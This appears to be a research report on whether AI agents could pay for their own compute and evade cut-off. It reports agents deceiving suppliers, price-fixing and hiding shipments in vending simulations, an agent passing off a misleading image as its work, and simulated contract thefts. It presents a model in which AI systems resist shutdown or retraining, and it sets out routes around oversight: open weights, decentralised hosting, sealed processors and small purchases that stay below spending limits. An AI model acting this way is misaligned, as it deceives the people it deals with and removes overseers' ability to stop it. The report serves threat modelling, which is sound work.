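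Chan and colleagues warned in January 2025 that this might have to happen soon, because agents then struggled to use websites built for humans, but might not for much longer. This is already changing. The agents in ChatGPT Wallet pay at shops' ordinary checkouts, so a shop can't assume that a customer outside the agent channel is human. OpenAI's agents sign their requests to show that they are software, but an agent in hiding wouldn't sign its requests.

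Requiring identification would hinder an AI actor most if sellers of important goods, such as compute, refused unidentified customers. Even then, an agent could use a stolen ID or persuade someone to lend theirs. An identified owner may also not know what the agent is doing. Identification is most useful when an agent does something its owner didn't intend during ordinary work, because investigators can contact someone who wants to stop it. It is less useful against an agent that someone deliberately released under a false name.

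An identified agent can also do harm without breaking any rule. The consultancy Thoughtworks points out that payment systems verify transactions one at a time, so a series of permitted purchases can add up to something the owner never wanted. An attacker or an AI actor could stay below a spending limit by making many small purchases. Thoughtworks recommends checking each payment against the agent's earlier ones and asking for further approval when the pattern changes or the agent uses a new supplier.

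### Who owns the money in an agent's wallet

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that current law treats an AI system as property. The system can't own anything, and the money it generates belongs to its owner. An agent that holds its own wallet controls the money but has no legal title to it. The owner might be entitled to the balance but unable to collect it without the private key.

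The same distinction applies to contracts. According to South and colleagues, 49 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises that automated processes can help to form agreements. An agent can therefore help its owner make a binding purchase, but it can't be a party to the contract, so it couldn't sue a customer who promised to pay the AI system itself and then refused.

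A company can own property and make contracts in its own name, and its assets are separate from those of its shareholders. If the law let software run a company, the company would own the money and the software would decide how to spend it. Creditors could sue the company, and human shareholders might still be able to replace the software or close the company. An AI system would gain lasting control only if the company needed no human owner or director, and then people could no longer trace its bank account to a person by the name on it.

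*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes treating agents as legally identifiable businesses. Separate bodies would set an agent's rules, carry out its work and judge the results. The proposal is a technical design from a foundation that promotes its own cryptocurrency token, and it can't give an agent legal status unless lawmakers agree.

### The game before property rights

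Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their argument concerns future systems of roughly human ability that plan strategically and have goals in conflict with ours. They leave aside systems that people can easily control, including today's, and systems so powerful that no law could restrain them.

Under current law, a company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals only partly match its own, because a better-matched replacement would be worth more. The system can't offer to pursue its own goals in its spare time and at its own expense, since the company owns all its time and money. It therefore has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game between humans and AI systems. In their model, an attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting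 down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000; AI systems 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0; AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. Attacking is worth 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. This is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 if both held back.

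A contract not to fight would not solve the problem, because whoever won a war could ignore the courts. A simple right not to be shut down would not solve it either, because it would benefit AI systems at humans' expense. Humans would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected the systems to grow stronger.

### The game after property rights

Salib and Goldstein's solution is a long series of small trades. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for some compute it could use as it liked. A court can enforce a contract of that size, so neither side gains by cheating. Property rights let the system keep what it earns, and the right to sue for harm prevents people from threatening it into a bad deal.

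In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000; AI systems 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0; AI systems 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best response to a partner who trades, but attacking is still the best response to an attacker. Peace therefore depends on trust. How much trust it takes can be worked out from the payoffs by comparing a plan to trade with a plan to attack at once:

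| Expected number of trades | Total gain for each side | How likely the other side must be to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | About 9% |

Salib and Goldstein are therefore right that peace becomes much easier if trade is worth far more than war. They also note that the trading must have no known end, since otherwise either side could plan to attack at the last trade.

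Their model gives future gains the same weight as immediate ones. They write that discounting future gains would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but this is true only for very patient players. If the first trade is worth 3 to a player and each later trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. No number of trades of that size would be enough, though larger trades could be. A small chance that trade will break down before the next deal has the same effect as impatience.

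Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human societies. In India, cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and most scholars of war find that trade between countries makes war less likely. But both examples involve groups of people with similar abilities, so they are weak evidence about AI systems that might one day need little from us.

Trade would continue only while humans had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every job. A system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its compute for more valuable work. A system short of energy would have less reason to hire them, because people need energy to live and the system might prefer to take it.

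### Giving AI systems the means to grow stronger

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system with property could save up to buy compute, weapons or political influence. But they argue that a system capable of threatening humans, but not of defeating them easily, would almost certainly attack if it had no rights, so property would at worst delay the war. The delay would make things worse only if the system used it to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade and no longer feared losing.

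To prevent that, they would forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight and deny them any right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. A system that owned property could pay fines, so it would have something to lose by breaking these rules.

This reply is persuasive only if war is otherwise almost certain. If ordinary safeguards would have kept the system under control, giving it property only adds a danger. Salib and Goldstein answer that such a system would be too weak for the money to matter much. If money were all it needed to become dangerous, they say, it was probably never under control, because it could have got resources by persuading people or copying itself across the internet. Their answer assumes those other routes are open, which anyone building a threat model has to establish.

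They also favour granting the rights early, to show AI systems that humans intend to cooperate. If this proved a mistake, they expect people to unite and withdraw the rights after a frightening incident. But an AI system could foresee that withdrawal, and would then have less reason to trust that its property was safe.

Fines and bans also require courts to find the AI system and its money, so property rights for AI would depend on the kind of identification that Chan and colleagues propose. Both schemes would need the same definition of a single AI system, which Salib and Goldstein leave open. If a thousand copies with the same goals each had an account, a fine that emptied one account might not deter the other copies.

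## Can agents earn more than they cost to run?

An agent that costs $168 a week to run and earns nothing would use up $10,000 in about 60 weeks. If it earned $100 a week, the same money would last about 147 weeks, and if it earned $168, it wouldn't draw on the $10,000 while that income continued. A threat model therefore needs an estimate of an AI actor's income as well as its starting balance, because even an income below running costs can keep an agent going much longer.

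### The break-even condition

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent funds itself when

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is the revenue it can expect on average. C_op is the cost of running it over the same period, which has five parts:

| Term | What it covers | Example for an agent that writes a blog |
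|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Inference, meaning the running of the model itself | Writing the posts |
| C_tool | Outside tools and services | Buying pictures |
| C_cloud | Rented servers and storage | Keeping the agent's program online |
| C_tx | Fees for cryptocurrency transactions | Paying suppliers from its wallet |
| C_retry | Money wasted on failures and repeated attempts | Rewriting a post that a website rejected |

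Qu and colleagues list language model calls under both inference and tools, so anyone using the formula needs to avoid counting them twice.

The cost of inference is often hard to predict, because an agent rereads its earlier work before each new action. *DigDig* (Smith, 2026) describes a study which found that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a model that answers questions about code. Tokens are the fragments of words that AI companies bill for. Suppose each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps, the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 5 million tokens to produce it. A task with ten times as many steps would require about a hundred times as much reading, unless the developer shortened the record.

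An agent can cover its costs on average and still go bankrupt in a bad month, so Qu and colleagues expect it to keep a reserve. Their formula leaves out human labour. Someone who opens the agent's accounts, corrects its mistakes and deals with unhappy customers without pay is a sponsor, even if the agent pays its own server bill.

### A blog that earns $200 a week

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that give a rough idea of the margins. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, says its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a full week. A LinkedIn user named Benavides reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or roughly ten cents a post. An agent with that income, MiniMax's running cost and no other expenses would make a profit of about $32 a week.

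The table shows how easily that surplus could change. Every row after the first is an invented variation.

| Variation | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reported figures | $200 | $168 | $32 profit |
| Retries add 20% to the running cost | $200 | $201.60 | $1.60 loss |
| The platform refuses to pay for a quarter of the posts | $150 | $168 | $18 loss |
| A person helps for two hours, at $20 an hour | $200 | $208 | $8 loss |
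| The agent finishes the posts in half the time and stops | $200 | $84 | $116 profit |

Neither figure is strong evidence, since one is a vendor's claim and the other comes from a social media post. Nothing indicates that Benavides's agent ran on MiniMax's model. Earnings from a single week also may not continue, because a platform that pays for blog posts may not want thousands more from the same source.

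### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI agents can do real freelance jobs, is a better source on legal income. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* as a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. According to the *Remote Labor Index* page of Epoch AI, a research institute, the test has 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

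The agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional produced. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and 16.1% according to The Decoder. For these newer tests, the researchers gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor if the job needed one. They capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

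The index doesn't report profit, but these caps allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent takes on 100 projects at $600 each, clients pay only for work that meets the professional standard, and the agent is as likely to succeed on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

| Model | Automation rate | Income from 100 projects | Cost if every project reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $3,780 | $5,000 |
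| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $4,980 | $5,000 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $9,480 | $15,000 |

The researchers set the caps high enough that most projects would finish below them, so the actual costs are lower than the caps. Opus 4.8 would probably have earned enough to pay for its model calls. Fable 5 would have done so if it had spent less than about $95 per project on average.

The cost of running the model may therefore no longer be the main obstacle to an agent covering its own costs this way. The agent would find it much harder to keep finding clients after disappointing at least five out of six of them. Freelance websites let customers rate the people they hire, so an agent with this record would soon have trouble getting work at any price.

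An agent could avoid the problem by accepting only jobs it was likely to do well, or by submitting only its good work. At present agents are poor judges of both. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to be too optimistic about what they have produced. Its automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own malformed 3D model. Only a judge who opened the model would have noticed. Adding a second agent to criticise the work improved results, but each round of criticism and revision costs money.

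One finding in the agents' favour is that their success rate doesn't fall as projects take human professionals longer, so some well-paid jobs may be no harder for them than small ones. A current model can finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

The index leaves out most of the business side of freelancing, such as finding a client, agreeing on a price, competing with other bidders and getting paid. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in this and two similar tests are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

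### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates some of what the freelance test omits. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays a $2 daily fee for the location, and the simulation ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money in its bank account at the end.

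Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, also runs an "arena" version in which several agents compete at one location. The table combines the company's September 2026 leaderboard with results from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance, alone | Average final balance, against the other two in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | |
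| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All of these models made many times their starting money. A skilled human could still do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

Andon Labs charts the cost of model calls separately from the balance, and both are needed to tell whether an agent earns more than it costs to run. Models write 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, that output would cost $600 to $1,000, and the input would add to the bill. A model near the top of the table could probably cover this, but one that made only a few hundred dollars could not.

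All three models took in less money in the arena, where they had to compete. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but its average takings were 27% lower than when it had the location to itself. Four games are too few for a precise estimate, but an agent that earns more than it costs to run when it has no competitors may not do so once other people run the same agent.

Some of the money in these simulations also came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 invented price histories for negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the older Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing among its competitors. A real supplier could stop selling to a customer that did this, or take the customer's owner to court, so agents that cheat would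 probably earn less in reality than in these simulations.

Other models' scores may be too low. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. The model interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its result may reflect how it acts when it suspects a test more than how well it could run a shop.

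### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs began trying the same idea in a real office in 2025. In Project Vend, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* credited Claudius with finding suppliers for unusual requests, but concluded that the company would not hire it to run a vending business.

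Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The team also gave Claudius records of its customers and of what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with a loss became rare, even as the business expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

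A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which would have added to the costs of a business that paid for its own model calls.

The shop eventually sold most goods for more than it paid for them, and in that sense The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* is right to call it profitable. But this doesn't show that the shop broke even, because Anthropic's account leaves out the cost of the models and the wages of the staff who delivered goods, stocked shelves and stepped in when the agents got into disputes with customers. The shop was also human-paid, since a person checked every purchase.

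The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's employees made trouble for Claudius on purpose, but they also bought from it because it was a novelty in their office. In December 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* ran another version, which started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

A few months earlier, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had similarly stated that none of the agents running the company's own machines had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The company has continued with newer models, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that within a year the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafés. That growth shows that people will pay to run such experiments, which is a form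 of sponsorship.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit selling to the public. The results page lists 15 businesses, including one that translates documents overnight and another that prints funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Ten had sold nothing, and none had made a profit.

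New businesses often lose money at first, so these results don't prove that the agents would never succeed. They do suggest that models that manage an existing business well may still be bad at starting one, which would help explain why the simulated shops look so much better. Vending-Bench provides a machine, a location and customers who want snacks, while an agent in the real contest has to offer something strangers want and get them to notice it.

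### Trading

An agent that trades on a market doesn't need customers, but it needs money to trade with. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the research company Nof1 ran for about two and a half weeks in late 2025, six AI models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%.

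The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, since one of the six models would have finished first even if they had all traded at random. Nof1 supplied the trading accounts and the money, so the models didn't have to pass an exchange's identity checks or raise their own capital.

Whether an agent can cover its running costs by trading depends heavily on how much money it starts with. Running an agent for the length of the contest at a dollar an hour would cost about $420. Qwen3 Max's 22% gain came to $2,200, which would easily have paid for that. With only $500 to invest, the same 22% would have brought in $110, and the agent would have made a loss despite trading just as well.

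### Income from theft

Agents might earn more from crime than from legal work. The best measurements come from Anthropic's December 2025 smart-contract study, the source of the $4.6 million in simulated thefts that Schneier on Security reported. Human thieves had already robbed these contracts, so the total shows how skilled the agents were, not how much they could earn.

A separate part of the study comes closer to the break-even condition. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. The models found two flaws and used them in simulated thefts worth $3,694, which is $218 more than the $3,476 cost of GPT-5's model calls.

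That is a surplus of about 6%, before any other costs. If a rival or the contract's owner had found the more valuable flaw first, GPT-5 would have made a loss. The study also leaves out the difficulty of keeping and spending stolen money. It used models from 2025, and stronger or cheaper ones should find more flaws for the same money. But thieves would then compete with many others who had the same models, and with owners who used them to repair their contracts.

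### A test of self-support

Qu and colleagues point out that few tests measure an agent's income and its costs together. A convincing test would give the agent a fixed sum at the start and nothing afterwards. The agent would pay the market price for its model calls, servers and tools, including failed attempts, and the researchers would charge it for every hour of human help. Its customers would be strangers with no interest in the experiment. Gifts and gains on cryptocurrency it already held would not count as earnings, which rules out most of the fortune attributed to the chatbot Truth Terminal.

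The test would also need to run for months. An agent that earned $200 a week until a platform closed its account in the sixth week would look self-supporting in a one-month trial. A longer trial would show whether it could find another source of income and whether it still made a profit after competitors copied its idea.

Researchers would have to report the results of every agent they started, because a single agent might succeed by luck. Suppose 20 agents started with $1,000 each, and after six months three had paid all their bills and still had at least $1,000. If a second group using the same methods did about as well, that would be good evidence that some agents can support themselves.

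A failure would be harder to interpret. Even if all 20 agents went bankrupt, the true success rate for such agents could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone who could start hundreds of them cheaply might still expect a few to survive.

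## Can money be turned into compute without a person?

An agent with $1,000 in its wallet can't use the money to keep running until somebody sells it compute. It can either buy model calls or rent a machine and run a model on it, and this choice determines who can later cut the agent off.

### Model calls and rented machines

An agent that buys model calls needs only a small, cheap server for its own program. The program sends the model a record of the task so far, receives the next step and carries it out. Every request passes through the provider's systems, and the provider can close the account at any time. If that happens, the agent can't plan or act until it finds another provider.

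An agent that rents a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, can run a model without a provider, but it needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so an agent built on one of those models would have to steal them. It could instead download an open-weight model, which would be somewhat less capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, cites external data that put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

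Model weights are also large. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on agents that copy themselves, estimates at least 1 terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters. Uploading that much over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days, though a data centre's connection could do it in hours. The agent would then need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model, unless it compressed the weights.

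| | Buying model calls | Renting a machine for the model |
|---|---|---|
| What a copy of the agent needs | Its program, instructions and memory | The same, plus the model's weights |
| Who can read what the agent asks the model | The model provider | The machine's owner, if the owner looks inside |
| Who can cut the agent off | The model provider; the host of the small server | The machine's owner or the company that rents it out |

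### Copying an agent without its model

*Personality Self-Replicators* concerns agents like those built with OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026. OpenClaw lets a language model of the user's choice work on long tasks. A few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Even with a long history, they would take about a second to upload.

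In the essay's example, Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the program. The two agents now have the same instructions and memory, but neither has a copy of the model.

Alice asked for this copy and is paying for it, so this is delegated payment. She can delete the server, and if both agents buy model calls through her account, she can stop them both by closing it. The essay's greater concern is copies that nobody is watching or that run where no person has direct control. Such an agent might start on free hosting or use a card its owner had left in the browser, but the essay predicts that it would eventually have to raise money.

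The essay describes the technical steps as trivial for current models, but test results are less clear. The UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in success rate from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 on 11 simplified tasks, from a set that includes passing identity checks and buying compute. It considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. Part of the disagreement may arise because the Institute's tests mainly involve models moving their own weights, while BobClaw moves only text.

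An agent of this kind depends on a model provider, but if one company closes its account, the agent can send the same files to another company's model. The new model might be less capable, or might refuse instructions that the old one followed, so the agent could keep its memory and still behave differently. When the essay appeared, only the most advanced models could run agents for long periods, but its author expected more models to become good enough, including open ones that an agent could run on rented machines.

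A host or provider can stop such an agent only after someone notices it, and a small server that calls a language model looks like many ordinary web applications. The essay recommends that hosts look for servers that make frequent model calls and check them for signs of danger, and that model providers learn to recognise the agents' calls. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software buys servers. This might catch an account that opened ten servers in a night, but it would be unlikely to catch one that opened a single server.

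The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which cost people money and reduce trust but don't threaten civilisation. It uses the malware Emotet to show how hard such programs are to remove. Authorities in eight countries seized Emotet's servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Hosts and model providers might likewise have to remove copies of an agent repeatedly.

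### What sellers ask for and what they can see

Sellers of compute set most of their own sign-up rules. The table describes common practice, from which any one company may differ.

| Seller | What it usually asks for | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | A name, email address, phone number and payment card; often a review before a new customer can rent many GPUs | The account's history, the machines it rents, how heavily it uses them and how much data they exchange |
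| Smaller GPU marketplace | An email address and payment in advance, by card or sometimes cryptocurrency | The account, its payments and its rentals; the owner of the individual machine may also be able to look inside |
| Model reseller that takes cryptocurrency | An account or a wallet, with credit bought in advance | The requests and replies that pass through it, and which models the customer uses |
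| Decentralised compute network | A wallet and payment in cryptocurrency | Payments and rentals on a public ledger; the owner of each machine may see the work it is doing |

A large cloud company's sign-up form is less strict than a bank's identity check, but requiring a payment card makes up for some of the difference because the bank has already identified the cardholder. A seller that takes cryptocurrency has to check identities itself or do without. Cloud companies also limit new accounts, so a customer who has just signed up may have to explain why they want 64 GPUs, though usually not why they want a small server.

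On a GPU marketplace, many independent owners rent out machines through one company. The company can close a customer's account, and each owner can withdraw a machine. But the company may have only an email address and a payment from the customer, and the machine's owner may never deal with the customer.

Model resellers buy model calls from several developers and sell them through one account. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as two services that accept cryptocurrency. The developer can read a suspicious request and refuse it, but may be unable to tell which of the reseller's customers sent it. The reseller can link all of a customer's requests and close the account, which cuts off every model the customer was reaching through it. Some sellers that use x402 don't require an account, so they have less information for linking a customer's requests.

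If Roland Bewick's account of his agent's Bitcoin purchases is accurate, some sellers will supply servers and model calls without involving a bank. But Bewick had set the agent up, so the episode doesn't show that an agent could have made the same purchases without anyone's help.

A check at sign-up also doesn't show that a person is making the later purchases. Cloud companies let customers order machines through software because businesses want their systems to expand automatically when demand rises. Once someone has opened an account and attached a card, an agent with the login can order machines without anyone's involvement, and the company will know who owes the money but not whether a person placed the order.

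### Decentralised networks and sealed processors

Decentralised compute networks use a blockchain to match customers with machines and handle payments. Allen and colleagues explain that the computers in a blockchain have to agree on the results of every program they run. That is practical for recording payments but would be extremely wasteful for running a language model, so the customer's work normally runs outside the blockchain, on one or a few owners' machines. If an owner switches off the machine an agent is running on, the agent survives only if it can find another machine and has kept a copy of its files elsewhere.

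In theory, no central company can ban the agent from the whole network, but a company may still run the network's website, maintain its software or control its token. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. They also criticise the industry for showing that decentralised AI can work but not how its costs compare with those of ordinary cloud companies. An agent on a tight budget may have to accept less running time in exchange for protection from a central host.

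One project, Moltbunker, claims to offer a network where agents can start and copy themselves without any gatekeeper. *Personality Self-Replicators* says Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam that will never work, but that somebody could plausibly build a working version within about a year. The essay recommends testing separately whether an agent could create such a service, open and fund an account on an existing one, or keep itself running there for a week. An agent that failed to build a network might still be able to use one that a person had built for profit.

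The owner of a machine can ordinarily inspect what is running on it, but not if the agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Some recent GPUs have this protection too, so a customer can hide both the agent's program and its model. To find out whether a customer was running a harmful agent, the owner would then have to rely on what could be observed from outside the TEE.

A TEE can also prove what it is running. The processor produces a signed certificate that identifies the program, and an outsider can check it without trusting the machine's owner. An agent's customers could use the certificate to confirm that its developer hadn't secretly replaced the program. For safety, a host could rent machines only to agents whose certified program included a spending limit or a way to shut them down. However, a certificate doesn't show that the agent will behave well, because a language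 model can make a harmful choice even when the software is exactly what the certificate describes.

| Question | Effect of a TEE |
|---|---|
| Can the machine's owner read the agent's memory or key? | No, barring flaws |
| Can the owner secretly change the program? | No, barring flaws |
| Can the owner switch the machine off? | Yes, as before |
| Can the host see how long the machine runs and how much data it exchanges? | Yes, as before |
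| Can a model provider read the agent's requests? | Yes, if the agent still buys calls from one |
| Can a dishonest website mislead the agent? | Yes, as before |

An agent that runs its program in a TEE but buys model calls elsewhere sends the model provider the instructions and memory that the TEE hides from its host. The provider could also close the agent's account. The agent gets the full benefit of sealed hosting only if the model runs inside the TEE too, which requires the weights and far more expensive machines.

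To move to another machine, the agent has to transfer its private key without exposing it. Developers often handle this with a key service that releases the key only to a TEE running an approved program. The agent therefore also depends on whoever approves the programs, because they could prevent it from restarting after a shutdown.

### What $1,000 and $100,000 buy

Compute prices vary between sellers and change often, so this example uses assumed round numbers instead of one company's prices. Suppose an agent calls its model once a minute, day and night. On each call, the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In an hour, it reads 3 million tokens and writes 60,000.

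Suppose a model reads 3 million tokens and writes 60,000 every hour. If it is a cheap model, priced at $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, this costs about $1 an hour, which matches the developer MiniMax's claim for its M2.5 model. With an expensive model, priced at $5 and $25, the same work costs $16.50 an hour.

Suppose a rented GPU costs $2 an hour and a server with eight GPUs can run an open-weight model for 20 such agents at once.

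| Purchase | Cost per hour | $1,000 buys | $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to a cheap model | $1 per agent | 60,000 calls, enough for one agent for about 42 days | 6 million calls, enough for 138 agents for 30 days |
| Calls to an expensive model | $16.50 per agent | About 3,600 calls, enough for one agent for 2.5 days | About 364,000 calls, enough for 8 agents for 30 days |
| A server with eight GPUs | $16 per server | 500 GPU-hours, enough for up to 20 agents for 2.6 days | 50,000 GPU-hours, enough for 8 servers and up to 160 agents for 30 days |

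The choice of model matters as much as a large change in the budget. With $1,000, an agent can run about 17 times as long on a cheap model as on an expensive one. But the cheap model may be worse at earning money or avoiding mistakes, so the extra running time could be less useful than it seems.

A single agent would waste most of a rented server's capacity, paying $16 an hour for work that costs $1 in calls to a cheap model. The server becomes cheaper with more than 16 agents. A smaller group therefore has a financial reason to keep buying model calls, so a provider can cut it off. A larger group could save money by running an open-weight model on the server, and would no longer depend on a model provider.

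These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If GPUs cost $1 an hour instead of $2, a server would pay for itself with more than eight agents. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently read, which would make calls cheaper for an agent that rereads the same record every minute. If the server could handle only five agents at once, renting would cost $3.20 per agent per hour, and calls to the cheap model would still cost less.

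An agent doesn't have to run all the time. If it worked for one hour a day at $1 an hour, $1,000 would pay for nearly three years of model calls. It would also need a small server to keep its program on, but these cost only a few dollars a month, and some hosts offer one free. A threat model based on continuous running could greatly underestimate how long such an agent might last.

### Identification rules for cloud companies

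US export law long treated renting out computing power differently from shipping chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, took the position in 2009 that the controls didn't cover cloud computing capacity, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in places where exporting the same chips would have required a licence.

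In January 2021, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). In October 2023, Joe Biden extended the order to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) put these requirements into a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required US providers to set up a Customer Identification Program, a form of KYC for foreign account holders.

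The proposed rule covers services, including free trials, on which customers can run software they choose, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). It would therefore apply to rented GPUs but probably not to model calls, where the provider chooses the software. An agent that bought model calls would still need a server for its own program, and the company renting out that server would have to follow the rule. The rule would not cover US customers, so an agent using an American's account would not need to pass the identity check for foreign customers.

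The proposal stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order, removing part of the proposal's legal basis but leaving his own 2021 order in place.

Later US rules have dealt mainly with access to chips by companies in China and other restricted countries. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China but requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

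BIS issued a broader rule in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips had apparently been free to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia. BIS now says its rules have prohibited this since 2023. BIS's legal authority may be open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed to change.

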